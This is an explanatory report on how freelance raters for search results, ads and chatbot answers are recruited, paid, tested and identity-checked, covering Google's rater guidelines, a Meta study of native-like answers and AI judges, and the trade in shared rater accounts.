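# Who rates training data for AI systems: recruiting, testing and checking freelance raters

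## Raters, vendors and clients: how rating work is organised

Search engines, advertising systems and chatbots depend in part on people who judge how good the software's output is. A person paid to do this, following written instructions, is called a rater, and also an annotator, evaluator or assessor. Few raters work directly for the client, the company whose product they judge and which orders and uses the ratings. Usually another company, the vendor, recruits the raters, tests them, pays them and checks their work.

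Clients pay for this because some of what they want to measure exists only as human judgement. Google's ranking software can match words and follow links, but people must ultimately judge whether a page is relevant and trustworthy, as Sullivan (2020) explained on the company's behalf in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*. The ratings would be of little use if every rater had a different idea of a good result, so the client writes guidelines that define each scale and work through typical and difficult cases. Google's current guidelines for Search, *General Guidelines* (2025), run to 182 pages and tell raters to keep their personal opinions, religious beliefs and political views out of their ratings.

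Raters work on tasks, each of which might be one search query with its results, one ad, or one chatbot answer, together with questions about it. Search and ad tasks usually belong to a locale, meaning a language as people use it in a particular country, which Google labels in the style of Hindi (IN) or English (SG). The rater represents the people who live there. One example in the guidelines is the query "mahila cricket sri lanka ka match", a search for a women's cricket match. The user typed it in Latin letters and partly in English, but it is a Hindi query, and few users in the Hindi (IN) locale could read an English page about the match. In Singapore, where English is the dominant language, an English Wikipedia page on Barack Obama is very helpful. Someone who learned Hindi from a textbook in Europe might well misjudge the cricket query, which is one reason vendors recruit by country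 as well as by language.

### One task, from request to rating

Suppose a Google engineer has an idea for changing how Search ranks recipes. Google draws a sample of searches, perhaps a few hundred, and assigns it to a group of raters. One of the searches is "carrot cake recipe", the example Sullivan uses.

A rater logs in to Google's rating website and presses a button to get a task. The task page gives the query, sometimes a map of where the user was, and any instructions specific to the project. In a side-by-side experiment, it also shows two sets of results, one from the current Search and one from Search with the proposed change. The rater reviews every page in the results and rates how well it achieves its purpose (Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest) and how useful it is for this particular search (Needs Met, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets). For a carrot cake page, the rater might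 check whether the instructions are easy to follow and whether the site has a calculator for doubling the recipe, then look up the author's reputation as a cook. The rater also says which set of results is better and why, checks the entries and submits the task.

A rater who finds a query too specialised can release the task by handing it back with a reason. The guidelines give the example of a query about cortisol secretion, where "lack expertise" would be a fair reason, and warn that raters may have to explain some of their releases. Releasing tasks presumably keeps some guesses out of the data, and it also leaves the hardest queries to whoever is willing to try them.

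Google pools each rating with others, so a single rating does not move a page up or down by itself. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, described the procedure to a US federal court in October 2023 (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*). Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into one score from 0 to 100 for the whole sample. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower Search's score by about half a point. Most changes to Search are far smaller than that, so raters must often have to detect tiny differences.

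Engineers and analysts weigh such results, together with live experiments on a small share of users, before deciding whether to launch the change. Google also uses the ratings as positive and negative examples to improve its systems, according to its public overview of the programme, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023).

The rater works for the vendor, but Google writes the rules, draws the sample and runs the website. The vendor recruits the rater and, under the guidelines, handles practical problems, such as which browser to use or what to do about a locale the rater does not know well enough. Other clients can hand over more of the process. *Data for Search & Ads*, a sales page from TELUS Digital, one of the larger vendors, advertises the company's own platform, with rater training and automated quality control.

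### Kinds of rating work

TELUS Digital, one vendor of ad and search rating, claims twenty years in the business and displays Google, Amazon and Microsoft as customers. Its job advertisement *Personalized Ads Evaluator* describes a freelance role of up to 20 hours a week. The rater judges how relevant ads are to the search terms and comments on their language and cultural fit.

Chatbot response rating applies the same idea to a model's answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies. Among other things, they look for flattery and for replies in which the chatbot presents itself as human-like. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details beforehand, though it acknowledged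 that some get through. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Cox that it also uses human review. Part of this work for Google's Gemini models went to the vendor GlobalLogic, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026), a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO.

One common format for rating chatbots is the preference comparison, in which a rater sees two or more outputs and says which is better. A developer can train a separate model, called a reward model, on a large number of these choices, so that it learns to give higher scores to the kind of output that raters prefer. Those scores then steer the training of the chatbot. (Google's side-by-side experiments are preference comparisons as well, between two sets of search results.)

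Clients pay experts to evaluate answers that ordinary users can't judge. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 as middlemen that supply coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to clients including OpenAI and Meta, at rates of up to $150 an hour. Mercor also sells to companies outside the AI industry. According to Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), experts help build tests from such a company's actual work, and the results show how well a model meets the company's requirements. This is a seller's account, since Foody runs Mercor and was announcing a new round of investment.

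These categories overlap in practice. Mercor presents itself as a network of experts, but it also hires contractors who review ordinary ChatGPT material.

### How many raters there are

Google had more than 10,000 search raters in August 2020, according to Sullivan. Google's latest published figure, from November 2023, is about 16,000, and Rijo was still using it in October 2026. Roughly 7,000 of these raters were in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Google says they speak more than 80 languages. An even spread would give each language at most 200 raters, but the spread is surely uneven because so many raters are in North America. Some locales must have few raters, which makes it harder to find a second and third person to check a rating.

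The work has grown faster than the published number of raters. Google ran 62,937 side-by-side experiments with its raters in 2019. In 2023 it ran 124,942, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, and its other search quality tests rose from 383,605 to 719,326. Both totals nearly doubled, while the number of raters rose by about 60 percent. Either each rater did more, or the average test used fewer ratings, or the 2020 figure of "more than 10,000" raters was well below the actual number.

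Figures for the rest of the industry are less precise. On an undated page, TELUS Digital advertises over 10,000 active evaluators for search and ads, and it also advertises a "community" of more than a million people for AI work of all kinds. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some OpenAI projects had more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document Cox saw. Foody claims over five million experts for Mercor in November 2026, about 300 times the number of Google's search raters. He says they get paid to train AI models but does not say how many work in any one month, and a figure that large probably includes many who signed up and did little or nothing.

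These figures should not be added together, because TELUS Digital counts Google among its customers and some people may appear in both companies' totals. Others work for several vendors at once. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, quotes a Venezuelan woman in Medellín who labels data for five platforms. The same report puts the number of data workers worldwide in the millions, but data work is much broader than rating and includes jobs such as outlining objects in photographs. Forecasts of the sector's revenue also differ widely. One consultancy expects more than $17 billion by about 2030, while the forecast Silva cites is only $10.2 billion by 2034.

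### Who answers to whom

Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 vendors for data work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The count is based on public information and is probably too low, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Some vendors are outsourcing firms, such as Appen and TELUS Digital, which typically employ or contract people to deliver a service. Others, such as Clickworker and Scale AI, are crowdwork platforms, where a large pool of people pick up work by the task or project. Platform workers may be paid only if the client approves their work.

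Clients have a commercial reason for secrecy, because rating tasks reveal what a company is trying to improve. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI, Google quickly cut ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's priorities. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can seldom tell which vendor's checks were used for which data.

A client can also change vendors. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, which got about 30 percent of its revenue from Google, and said that the work would go to new suppliers. Appen's raters had been training the model that Google now calls Gemini. A switch like this can replace the raters as well as the vendor, and the old vendor's knowledge of which raters were careful may be lost.

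### The order of the checks

Vendors differ in the details but usually follow a similar sequence. A person applies, the vendor verifies their identity, and the applicant studies the guidelines and takes a qualification exam on them. TELUS International AI's *Personalized Ads Evaluator*, an advertisement for ad raters, requires both the identity check and the exam before hiring; the exam is open-book, and the vendor sends out the guidelines in advance. Those who pass start paid work and then face audits, meaning any checks on their work after hiring. TELUS Digital's advertisement for Hebrew-speaking raters in Israel mentions "standard quality assurance checks" for as long as the agreement runs, and on OpenAI's projects some contractors review the work of others. When the agreement ends, the vendor can renew it or let it lapse, though a bad audit may lead the vendor to end it sooner. Mercor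 told Cox that it immediately removes people from a project once it confirms they used AI on a task.

All of these checks cover a person or a sample of work at a particular time, but the client is paying for the ratings that come afterwards, most of which nobody will review. A check may therefore show little about the ratings that follow it. One contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox of either choosing between outputs at random or deliberately choosing the worst. An exam would not protect against the second habit, since a person who can reliably pick the worst answer knows which answers are better.

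## What raters judge: ad relevance, language and cultural fit

Ad raters judge relevance, language quality and cultural fit separately, because the three have little to do with each other. Relevance is how well the ad matches what the searcher was probably looking for. Language quality is whether the text is correct and sounds natural to a native speaker. Cultural fit is whether the ad suits the holidays, manners and tastes of people in the locale where it will appear.

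TELUS International AI asks its ad raters to judge relevance, language and cultural fit, with the aim of improving the ads' content, quality and layout. Welocalize focuses almost entirely on relevance. Its *Ads Quality Rater*, a job advertisement for people in the United States who can judge ads in English and Spanish, describes the work as telling an AI program how well it chose ads for the user's keywords. Welocalize wants people who "know what people want based on a few keywords". It treats language and culture as hiring requirements, and asks for fluent Spanish, a strong understanding of English and a comfortable knowledge of popular culture.

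### An invented ad

Ad guidelines are confidential, and Welocalize has its raters sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the following example is invented.

On 1 October someone in Toronto searches for "turkey". The locale is English (CA). The ad system picks this ad:

*Fresh farm turkeys, delivered to your door. Order by November 20 for Thanksgiving.*

To judge relevance, the rater has to decide whether "turkey" means the bird or the country, and can't be sure from one word. Canadians celebrate Thanksgiving on the second Monday in October, less than two weeks away, so many of these searchers probably want a bird. An ad for turkeys matches that meaning, but a rater would be wrong to fail an ad for flights to Istanbul, since it matches the other one.

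The language needs no correction. A grammar checker would pass the ad, and so would most native speakers of English.

The cultural fit is bad because November 20 suits Thanksgiving in the United States, which falls on the fourth Thursday of November. Canada celebrates Thanksgiving in October, so a family there that trusted the ad could get its turkey more than a month late. A careful rater in Texas might miss this, which is presumably why TELUS International AI asks for three years' residence and familiarity with local business, media, sport, news and culture.

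The wrong date also makes the ad less relevant, because a turkey that comes after the holiday is little use to the searcher. But an ad can be relevant and still fit the culture poorly. If the advertiser corrects the date but keeps a picture of Pilgrims in buckled hats, who belong to the American story of Thanksgiving, the ad will look foreign even though the searcher can now get a turkey in time.

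| Ad shown for "turkey", English (CA), 1 October | Relevance | Language | Cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh turkeys for Thanksgiving, order by November 20 | Right product, too late | Good | Poor |
| Fresh turkeys for Thanksgiving, order by October 7, with a picture of Pilgrims | Good | Good | Poor |
| Turkeys fresh for the Thanksgiving, you order until October 7 | Good | Poor | Good |
| Flights from Toronto to Istanbul | Good, for the other meaning | Good | Good |
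| Winter tires, fitted while you wait | Poor | Good | Good |

Relevance, language and cultural fit should be judged separately because each problem needs a different fix. Rewriting the tire ad would not help, because the ad system should never have picked it for this search. The ad in broken English needs an editor, and the ad with the Pilgrims needs someone who knows Canada. If the rater gave each ad a single score out of five, all three could get a two, and the client would not know what to fix.

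### Google's two scales

Google's guidelines for Search are public, so they offer a much better view of how a client turns "relevant" into something thousands of people can score in the same way. The current edition was a minor update, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. (AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google puts above some results.)

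Raters must judge Page Quality without considering the search. They first work out the page's purpose. A page gets the Lowest rating if its purpose is harmful or deceptive, or if the page is untrustworthy or spam. They rate any other page on how well it achieves its purpose, considering the accuracy of the main content, the effort, originality and skill behind it, and the reputation of the site and the author. They have to research reputation in every Page Quality task. For a page on ibm.com, Google suggests a search for IBM that leaves out IBM's own site, because companies tend to describe themselves favorably.

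The scale has five named grades and four half-steps between them. No type of page is inherently better than another, so an encyclopedia article doesn't automatically rate higher than a joke. Google's examples of Highest quality include a film student's video about his mother's cat and an error page with a clever cartoon. Google sets stricter standards for topics that could affect people's health, money or safety, or the welfare of society, which it calls "Your Money or Your Life".

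Needs Met depends on the search as well as the result, so the rater starts with the possible meanings of the search, which Google calls interpretations. The dominant interpretation is what most users mean, though some searches do not have one. A common interpretation is what many or some users mean. A reasonable minor interpretation is rarer but still worth serving, and an unlikely one is possible in theory. For "mercury" in the United States, the planet and the chemical element are common interpretations, an insurance company and a maker of boat engines are reasonable minor ones, and a British aircraft from the Second World War is unlikely. Google also lists "no chance" interpretations, such as an overheated pet for "hot dog". In November 2023 Google simplified the definitions of its grades and said this involved no major shift in the guidelines (Tucker, 2023).

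| Needs Met grade | When it applies | One of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Meets | Nearly all users want one specific result, and this is it | "amazon": Amazon's website |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for a dominant, common or reasonable minor interpretation | "michael jordan": the Wikipedia article about him |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful for one of those interpretations | "emperor penguin": a 14-second video of a chick walking up to an adult |
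| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for one of those interpretations, or helpful for an unlikely one | "hot dog": a page about an obscure 1984 film of that name |
| Fails to Meet | Useless to all or almost all users | "german cars": the homepage of Subaru, a Japanese company |

A page about boat engines can earn Highly Meets for the search "mercury" if it is very helpful to people who want boat engines, just as a page about the planet can if it is very helpful to people who want the planet. The grade is therefore a poor guide to how many users a result would please. Google wants varied results for ambiguous searches, and rewarding only the most popular meaning would work against that. A page earns no credit just for containing the search words. One example of a failing result in the guidelines is a page about tooth loss in pike, for a search about a five-year-old child's teeth.

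The two scales can give the same result very different ratings. If someone searches for the number of octaves on a guitar and the result shows the number on a piano, the piano page may deserve a Page Quality rating of High, but the result still gets Fails to Meet because, as Google puts it, "Useless is useless." The scales are not fully independent, though. An untrustworthy page cannot get Highly Meets, and a scam gets Fails to Meet even if it is on topic. The exception is when a user clearly asks for a particular website, which then gets Fully Meets however bad it is.

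The Needs Met rating also covers the questions about culture and place that ad raters answer, but mostly doesn't score them separately. In one example, a user in Naperville, Illinois, wants a company to remove a possum from the attic, and the result is the homepage of a pest control firm in Australia. The service is right and the English is presumably fine, but the result gets Fails to Meet, the same grade as the pike example. An engineer who saw only the grade could not tell whether the result had the wrong topic or the wrong country.

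Raters judge language somewhat separately. They put a Foreign Language flag on pages that most people in the locale cannot read, even if the raters themselves can. For Catalan in Spain, they don't flag pages in Catalan, Spanish or English. English pages are never flagged in any locale, but they can still fail on Needs Met, as one might for the Hindi cricket query. But someone who types "Harvard website" in Hindi wants Harvard's English-language site, so it gets Fully Meets. No rule about languages would get all of these cases right, so Google leaves much of the decision to the rater's knowledge of the place.

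All of this concerns whether users can read the page. Neither scale has a separate grade for whether the writing sounds native, though that is much of what an ad rater judges.

### Comparing two sets of results

Page Quality and Needs Met grade one result at a time, so they can miss problems with the results page as a whole. If every result for "mercury" were a very good article about the planet, each could earn Highly Meets, but a user trying to fix a Mercury boat engine would find nothing useful.

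Side-by-side tests, like the one for the carrot cake recipe, can catch this. A rater comparing whole sets of results can notice repetition, a missing meaning, or a good result at the bottom. The rater's reason matters because engineers can't tell from the preference alone which of these the rater noticed.

Raters may prefer one set of results even when both are bad, though, so engineers need ratings of individual results to tell whether either set is good. For some changes neither method is much use, and Google asks narrower questions. To test spelling correction, it asks raters whether the original search contains a misspelling and whether the suggested correction is accurate. It may also ask raters what language a page is in.

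### Rating a chatbot's answers

In OpenAI's Project Lily, too, raters have to consider what the user wants. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt and summarises what the user seems to be asking ChatGPT to do before rating and critiquing a set of answers. Under one of the instruction guides that Cox saw, an excellent answer shows an understanding of the user's intent and gives accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

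The summary records how a contractor interpreted the request, which a Google rater may not write down. Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and writes "can you fix this?" One contractor takes this as a request to correct the spelling, and another as a request to rewrite the letter. An answer that only corrects four typos will look excellent to the first contractor and lazy to the second. If OpenAI compares their summaries, it can see that they disagree about what the user wanted, and perhaps not about the quality of the answer.

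The contractors also know more about the user than search raters do. A "user memories summary" appears above some prompts and describes what the person has used ChatGPT for, and sometimes the part of the world where they live. A Lily contractor therefore judges cultural fit for one person, while a search rater has to imagine everyone in a locale who might type a given word. But the contractor cannot ask the user anything, and a few lines about someone's past chats may be misleading as well as helpful.

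### Judging native-like answers in 47 languages

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a large study at Meta, examined whether people can judge language and cultural fit consistently. The test was whether chatbot answers read as if a native speaker had written them. The study covered 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English, separate European and South American varieties of Spanish and Portuguese, and Hindi in Latin letters.

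The researchers divided native-like quality into four dimensions. Fluency is whether the answer is coherent, clear and free of grammatical errors. Tone is whether it is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair. Localised tone is whether it uses local expressions and respects local manners. One prompt for this is about how to politely ask for a second helping at a family gathering in the country concerned. Localised factuality is whether the answer is true and complete for that place, for instance when it covers what a guest might help prepare for a local holiday and what it symbolises.

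Fluency is close to what an ad rater means by language quality, while cultural fit falls under two other headings, localised factuality and localised tone. In the turkey ad, the November date would fail on factuality and the Pilgrims on tone. The distinction is useful because a rater can look up a date but probably has to have lived somewhere to know what feels foreign there.

The team wrote prompts in English with blanks for the nationality, country or holiday. Native speakers from each region translated them and filled in the blanks. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick then produced two answers to each prompt. At least three raters, also native speakers from the region, scored both answers from 1 to 5 using a detailed rubric. These raters had passed a screening test, and one or two experts per language gave them feedback. The dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers and 81,014 annotations.

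The raters agreed closely. Whitehouse and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.82 for fluency, 0.83 for localised tone, 0.84 for localised factuality and 0.86 for tone. In an earlier dataset covering ten Indian languages, which used different scales, it was only 0.54.

Tone had the highest alpha, which is a little surprising because it sounds the most subjective. The reason may be partly statistical, since scores for tone were more spread out than scores for fluency, and alpha tends to be higher when the items really differ. The rubrics, screening and experts' feedback probably helped on every dimension. Each prompt tested only one dimension, so the data cannot show how often a fluent answer was locally wrong, the error a client abroad would be least likely to notice.

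The researchers then had eight AI models score the same answers. They used each model's scores to work out which answer it rated higher, or whether the two tied, and compared the result with the human verdict. GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict in 42 percent of cases when it scored the answers one at a time, and in 59 percent when it saw both together. The other seven models also did much better when they saw both. Reinforcement learning on the human ratings, which rewards a model for scoring as people did, brought Llama 4 Scout to 63 percent. The researchers describe the trained model as on par with human raters.

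The models did better in some language varieties than in others. A smaller trained judge matched people's preferences in 82 percent of cases for Turkish and 38 percent for Bengali in Bangladesh. Both figures are rough, because there were fewer than 40 test pairs per variety on average. Localised factuality was the hardest dimension for the models. Training on English alone did not carry over to the other varieties.

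Whitehouse and colleagues then used the smaller judge to train a chatbot, leaving out localised factuality because the judge was too weak at assessing it. Human raters in ten widely used languages compared the chatbot's answers before and after this training. They preferred the new answers in 56 percent of cases and the old ones in 35 percent, and their average score rose by 0.36 points on the five-point scale. The trained Llama 4 Scout judge, scoring in the same ten languages, rated the new answers higher in 70 percent of cases, and its average score rose by 0.86 points. The training helped, but the judge's estimate of the gain was more than twice the human raters' estimate.

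The researchers suspect that model judges favour an exaggerated version of native speech style. If so, a model might rate an answer full of local slang higher than local people would. The judges in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current models are far stronger, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. The inflated gain is more worrying, because it came from a judge that had seemed as good as people on the ordinary test.

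### Whom a rater represents

Google tells its raters to represent the people in their locale. This could mean acting as a local informant, who knows what people there can read, what they mean by a search and how far they will travel for a library. It could also mean giving the ratings that those people would give. Much of the guidelines fits the first reading. The second is harder to reconcile with them, because Google also tells raters what to value.

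A search such as "breast" may be for medical information or pornography. Google instructs raters to treat the medical or anatomical meaning as dominant, even if many users are looking for porn, so raters must set aside what they know about what most people in their locale want. Similarly, unless the user is clearly looking for an alternative view, a medical page must reflect established medical consensus to earn Highly Meets, even if the remedy it describes is popular where the rater lives.

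Google can also change these values without any change in what people in the locales think. Rijo notes that Google added first-hand experience to the qualities raters look for in a page in December 2022, and in January 2025 let raters give the Lowest rating to pages that were made with automated tools and add little value. When Google published the full guidelines in 2015, Mimi Underwood of Google said they "reflect what Google thinks search users want", which is a more modest claim than saying they represent users.

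There is a good case for the medical rule, because someone who looks up the symptoms of dehydration wants a correct answer and often cannot tell whether they have got one. A rater who insists on accuracy serves what that person wants, even if they would have been happy with a worse page. The case is weaker for "breast", where Google has decided that showing porn to someone who did not ask for it is worse than disappointing someone who did. That may well be the right decision, but local users did not make it. OpenAI makes a similar choice when it has contractors look for flattery in ChatGPT's answers, since plenty of users may enjoy it.

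Raters are also an odd sample of the people they represent. Every rater for Hindi (IN) has to get through a long manual in English, which most of the users they represent could not do. Google acknowledges the problem ("We know that you can read English (you are reading this document!)") and asks these raters to imagine not understanding a page that they do understand. Raters must also turn off their ad blockers, so they represent a user who sees all the ads. The number of raters per language can also be small. MENLO had between 429 and 530 raters for each dimension, or about ten per language variety on average.

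MENLO's raters shared a rubric as well as a region, so their high agreement (an alpha of 0.84) could reflect a common sense of what sounds right in Brazil or successful training in what Meta's researchers were looking for. It most likely reflects both. Researchers could test how much the rubric mattered by having local people who had never seen it rate the same answers.

Even a rater who knew the local language and culture perfectly would have to decide which local people to speak for. Welocalize's raters cover Spanish for the whole United States, where a *torta* is a sandwich to a family from Mexico and a cake to a family from Venezuela. Raters from these two backgrounds may give different ratings to an ad for birthday cakes shown after a search for "tortas", and neither would be wrong.

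## Recruitment and identity checks

A vendor that needs Spanish-speaking raters in the United States screens applicants by facts such as where they have lived and which languages they speak, because it can't test each one on everything people there know about holidays, shops and sandwiches. These facts are easier to verify and usually go with that knowledge. The vendor then has to check whether they are true and whether they describe the person who will do the ratings.

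### Who can apply to rate ads and search results

Vendors advertise ordinary rating work widely, on job sites and university careers pages, and often ask for no experience. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer*, an advertisement for search raters on a University of North Carolina at Charlotte jobs page, is fairly typical. Applicants, like the company's ad raters, must have lived in the United States for the past three years and know its culture and current affairs. They also need excellent English and their own computer, smartphone and broadband connection. TELUS International AI also wanted its ad raters to have antivirus software and a barcode scanner on their phones. In February 2026 it still asked for active use of Google+, a social network that Google closed to the public in 2019, so it evidently doesn't enforce every requirement.

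The three-year residence rule is a rough substitute for local knowledge. Someone who moved from Mexico to Texas two years ago can't rate for the United States, and couldn't rate for Mexico under the same rule, though they may know both places well. An American who rarely goes out or follows the news still meets the rule.

Raters work as independent contractors and choose their own hours when tasks are available. TELUS Digital states that this arrangement creates no employment relationship. In Italy, Welocalize requires raters to be at least 18 and either registered as freelancers or able to register, and it asks for their VAT number.

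| Advertisement | Country | Date | Hourly pay | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TELUS Digital, search rater | United States | Closed 31 December 2025 | $14 | 10 to 25 |
| TELUS International AI, ad rater | United States | Closed 22 February 2026 | Not stated | Up to 20 |
| TELUS Digital, search rater | United States | Closed 21 October 2026 | $14 | 20 |
| Welocalize, ad rater (Urdu) | India | Undated | About $2.40 | 5 to 20 |
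| Welocalize, ad rater (Italian) | Italy | Undated | Up to $12 before tax | 5 to 20 |

The hourly figures are estimates, because raters are paid per task, so slower raters earn less per hour. TELUS Digital's rate stayed the same for almost ten months. The earlier advertisement also offered a $150 bonus, worth nearly eleven hours' pay, to people who passed the exam and the identity check, sent in their documents within seven days and stayed active for three months.

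Pay varies far more by country. Welocalize advertises the same job title in Italy and India, but a rater working 20 hours a week could earn up to $240 in Italy and about $48 in India. The comparison is rough because neither advertisement has a date. Still, a gap this large gives someone in a low-paid country a strong reason to work under the name of someone in a high-paid one.

Welocalize's Indian applicants go through an automated process at their own pace, with no formal interview. Some may start paid work without ever speaking to anyone at the company. In that case, nearly everything Welocalize knows about who they are comes from the identity check.

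### How vendors find specialists

Vendors of expert work look for unusual people, whereas ad raters are valued for being fairly ordinary residents. Handshake began as a careers network for students, so it can recruit from its own members. Mercor pays for referrals and also gets candidates from other recruiters. AInauten's *You Could Be Next*, a digest of a March 2026 magazine feature, includes the story of Katya, an unemployed writer. A company called Crossing Hurdles offered her copywriting jobs starting at $45 an hour. Its link led to Mercor, which asked her to do an interview on camera with an AI named Melvin. She thought it "the sketchiest thing in the world" and closed the page, but looked into Mercor when another invitation came a few weeks later.

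Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology firms through AI interviews, according to an extract from the same feature on the site beSpacific. They moved into training data after AI developers kept asking them for professionals.

Mercor's *AI Interview* sets out the rules for applicants. Applicants need a working camera and microphone and must keep their whole face in view. They can take a practice interview as often as they like and retake the real one up to three times. Mercor asks them to save retakes for technical problems, and hiring managers can see how many they have used. Applicants can use one interview for several applications.

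An interview can test whether the person on camera can discuss contract law, and it also records their face and voice. Mercor adds a background check that covers credentials and criminal history. Universities and licensing bodies keep records of credentials, so they are easier to verify than a rater's sense of what sounds natural in Ohio.

Expert pay is much higher but very uneven. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily survey by the job board AITraining.jobs, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. For medicine and nursing roles in all countries, the median was $180 at Handshake's AI division and $37 at Invisible. Mercor's median for testing models for unsafe behaviour was $50 for roles open to US residents. Mercor pays poets more, at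 $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*.

An offer of $300 an hour doesn't guarantee many hours. Mercor said around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to the extract on beSpacific. That is less than 1% of the five million experts Foody claimed the company had in November 2026.

### An identity check, step by step

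When someone applies to rate chatbot answers, the vendor will probably hand the identity check to a specialist company. TELUS Digital has used Sumsub since 2024. Mercor uses Persona, as does Outlier, the platform where Scale AI's freelancers write prompts and rate model answers.

To start the identity check, Ana chooses the type of identity document and the country that issued it, then photographs the front and back. Next she takes a selfie, either a photo or a short video. These steps come from Entrust's *Document and Biometric Capture Experience*, a demonstration by another verification company. Software then checks whether the document is genuine, whether Ana's face matches the photograph on it, and whether the selfie is fake.

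Ana could have a Spanish passport while living in Argentina, so checking her location takes other evidence. The IP address of her internet connection usually shows roughly where she is. Persona combines the face match with signals from an applicant's device and network. Welocalize forbids its Indian applicants to hide their IP address during hiring. Platforms such as Outlier also tie an account to a local phone number, an address and a tax number, according to *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group.

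The vendor also wants to know whether Ana already has an account. TELUS Digital tells applicants in its *Notice and Consent Request* (2024) that one purpose of the check is to prevent multiple accounts. A vendor could search its records for the same document number, phone number or bank account. Duplicate accounts matter because clients pool the ratings of several people. If Ana had three accounts and rated the same ad on each, the client might think three people had independently agreed.

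TELUS Digital accepts only one search rater per household and may remove every account in a household that breaks the rule. The rule makes duplicate accounts easier to spot, since two accounts at one address are suspicious whoever owns them. It also prevents honest couples and flatmates from both working as raters.

*Identity Verification*, a help page from another vendor, OneForma, describes a manual review for applicants who don't immediately pass or fail. The review usually takes one or two business days. Applicants have up to three attempts, and a blurred photograph can use up one of them.

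### Four claims about a rater

The conclusion that the vendor knows who is rating its chatbot answers combines four claims. When Ana passes the check, her result supports some of them much more strongly than others.

| Claim | Evidence from a check at entry | Need for repeated checks |
|---|---|---|
| The person exists | A genuine identity document | Little |
| The person is the applicant | A live face that matches the document | Some, if someone else could take over the application |
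| The person lives in the locale | Address, phone number, tax number and internet connection | Yes, because people move |
| The person does the work | None | Yes, throughout the contract |

The document is good evidence that Ana is a real person, and the face match is good evidence that she took part in the application. A good enough forgery can defeat either check, but nothing Ana does later will make either conclusion untrue.

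Residence is harder to establish. Ana's internet connection only suggests where she is at the time of the check, and her home address may be out of date. The advertisements for US raters require three consecutive years' residence, which a selfie or IP address can't prove. A vendor could ask for old tax records or leases, but none of these advertisements mentions them, so vendors may largely take the applicant's word for it. Ana could also move to Berlin a month after passing, and her knowledge of Spain would gradually become outdated.

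The fourth claim concerns future work. If Ana passes the check and then lets someone in another country use her account, it is still true, as the check found, that she exists, applied and lives in Seville. But the ratings come from someone the vendor has never seen, who may not have taken the qualification exam.

Only later checks can catch someone else working on a rater's account. Suppose a vendor asks for a selfie without warning in one out of twenty working sessions, chosen at random. If another person does forty sessions on the account, the chance of at least one check is about 87 percent. But the account holder can still pass if they are nearby to take the selfie, so a pass shows only that they were available at that moment.

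Vendors differ on how often to repeat the identity check, and so do two versions of Mercor's guide. People usually take it again each time they accept a new offer, according to *ID Verification*, but usually only once, according to *Complete ID Verification*. Scale AI's privacy policy allows for selfies, identity documents and recordings at signup and "periodically" afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

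Screen monitoring is of limited help in checking the fourth claim. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a program that captures the worker's screen about once a minute on some Outlier projects. Scale says the program can't record the webcam. The images may reveal that somebody is copying answers from a chatbot, but they don't show who is typing. Mercor requires a desktop program called Insightful for project work, and the same limit applies to any tool that records only the screen.

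### Sold and shared accounts

AlgorithmWatch's reporters found people buying and selling accounts for Outlier and other platforms in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. The reporters posed as a man with Spanish residence and identity papers, and someone with a Kenyan phone number wanted to open an Outlier account in his name, to use or perhaps to sell. They broke off contact when Outlier's system asked for the identity document. If they had continued, the account would have been in the name of a real resident of Spain who had no intention of doing any work.

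The reporters also advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40 percent of its earnings. Six people in Kenya replied, and all said they could work on accounts from other countries. One said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half the earnings. Outlier's sister platform Remotasks operated on a large scale in Kenya until March 2024, so many people there already knew how to do the job.

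The available figures are only a rough guide to the scale. The WhatsApp group in the Spanish experiment had about 1,000 members, and the man who wanted to open the account claimed to get ten false accounts a day. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counts at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, about 40 of which were removed for breaking Facebook's rules. It also cites internal records showing that Scale AI had fought such fraud and restricted users from some countries.

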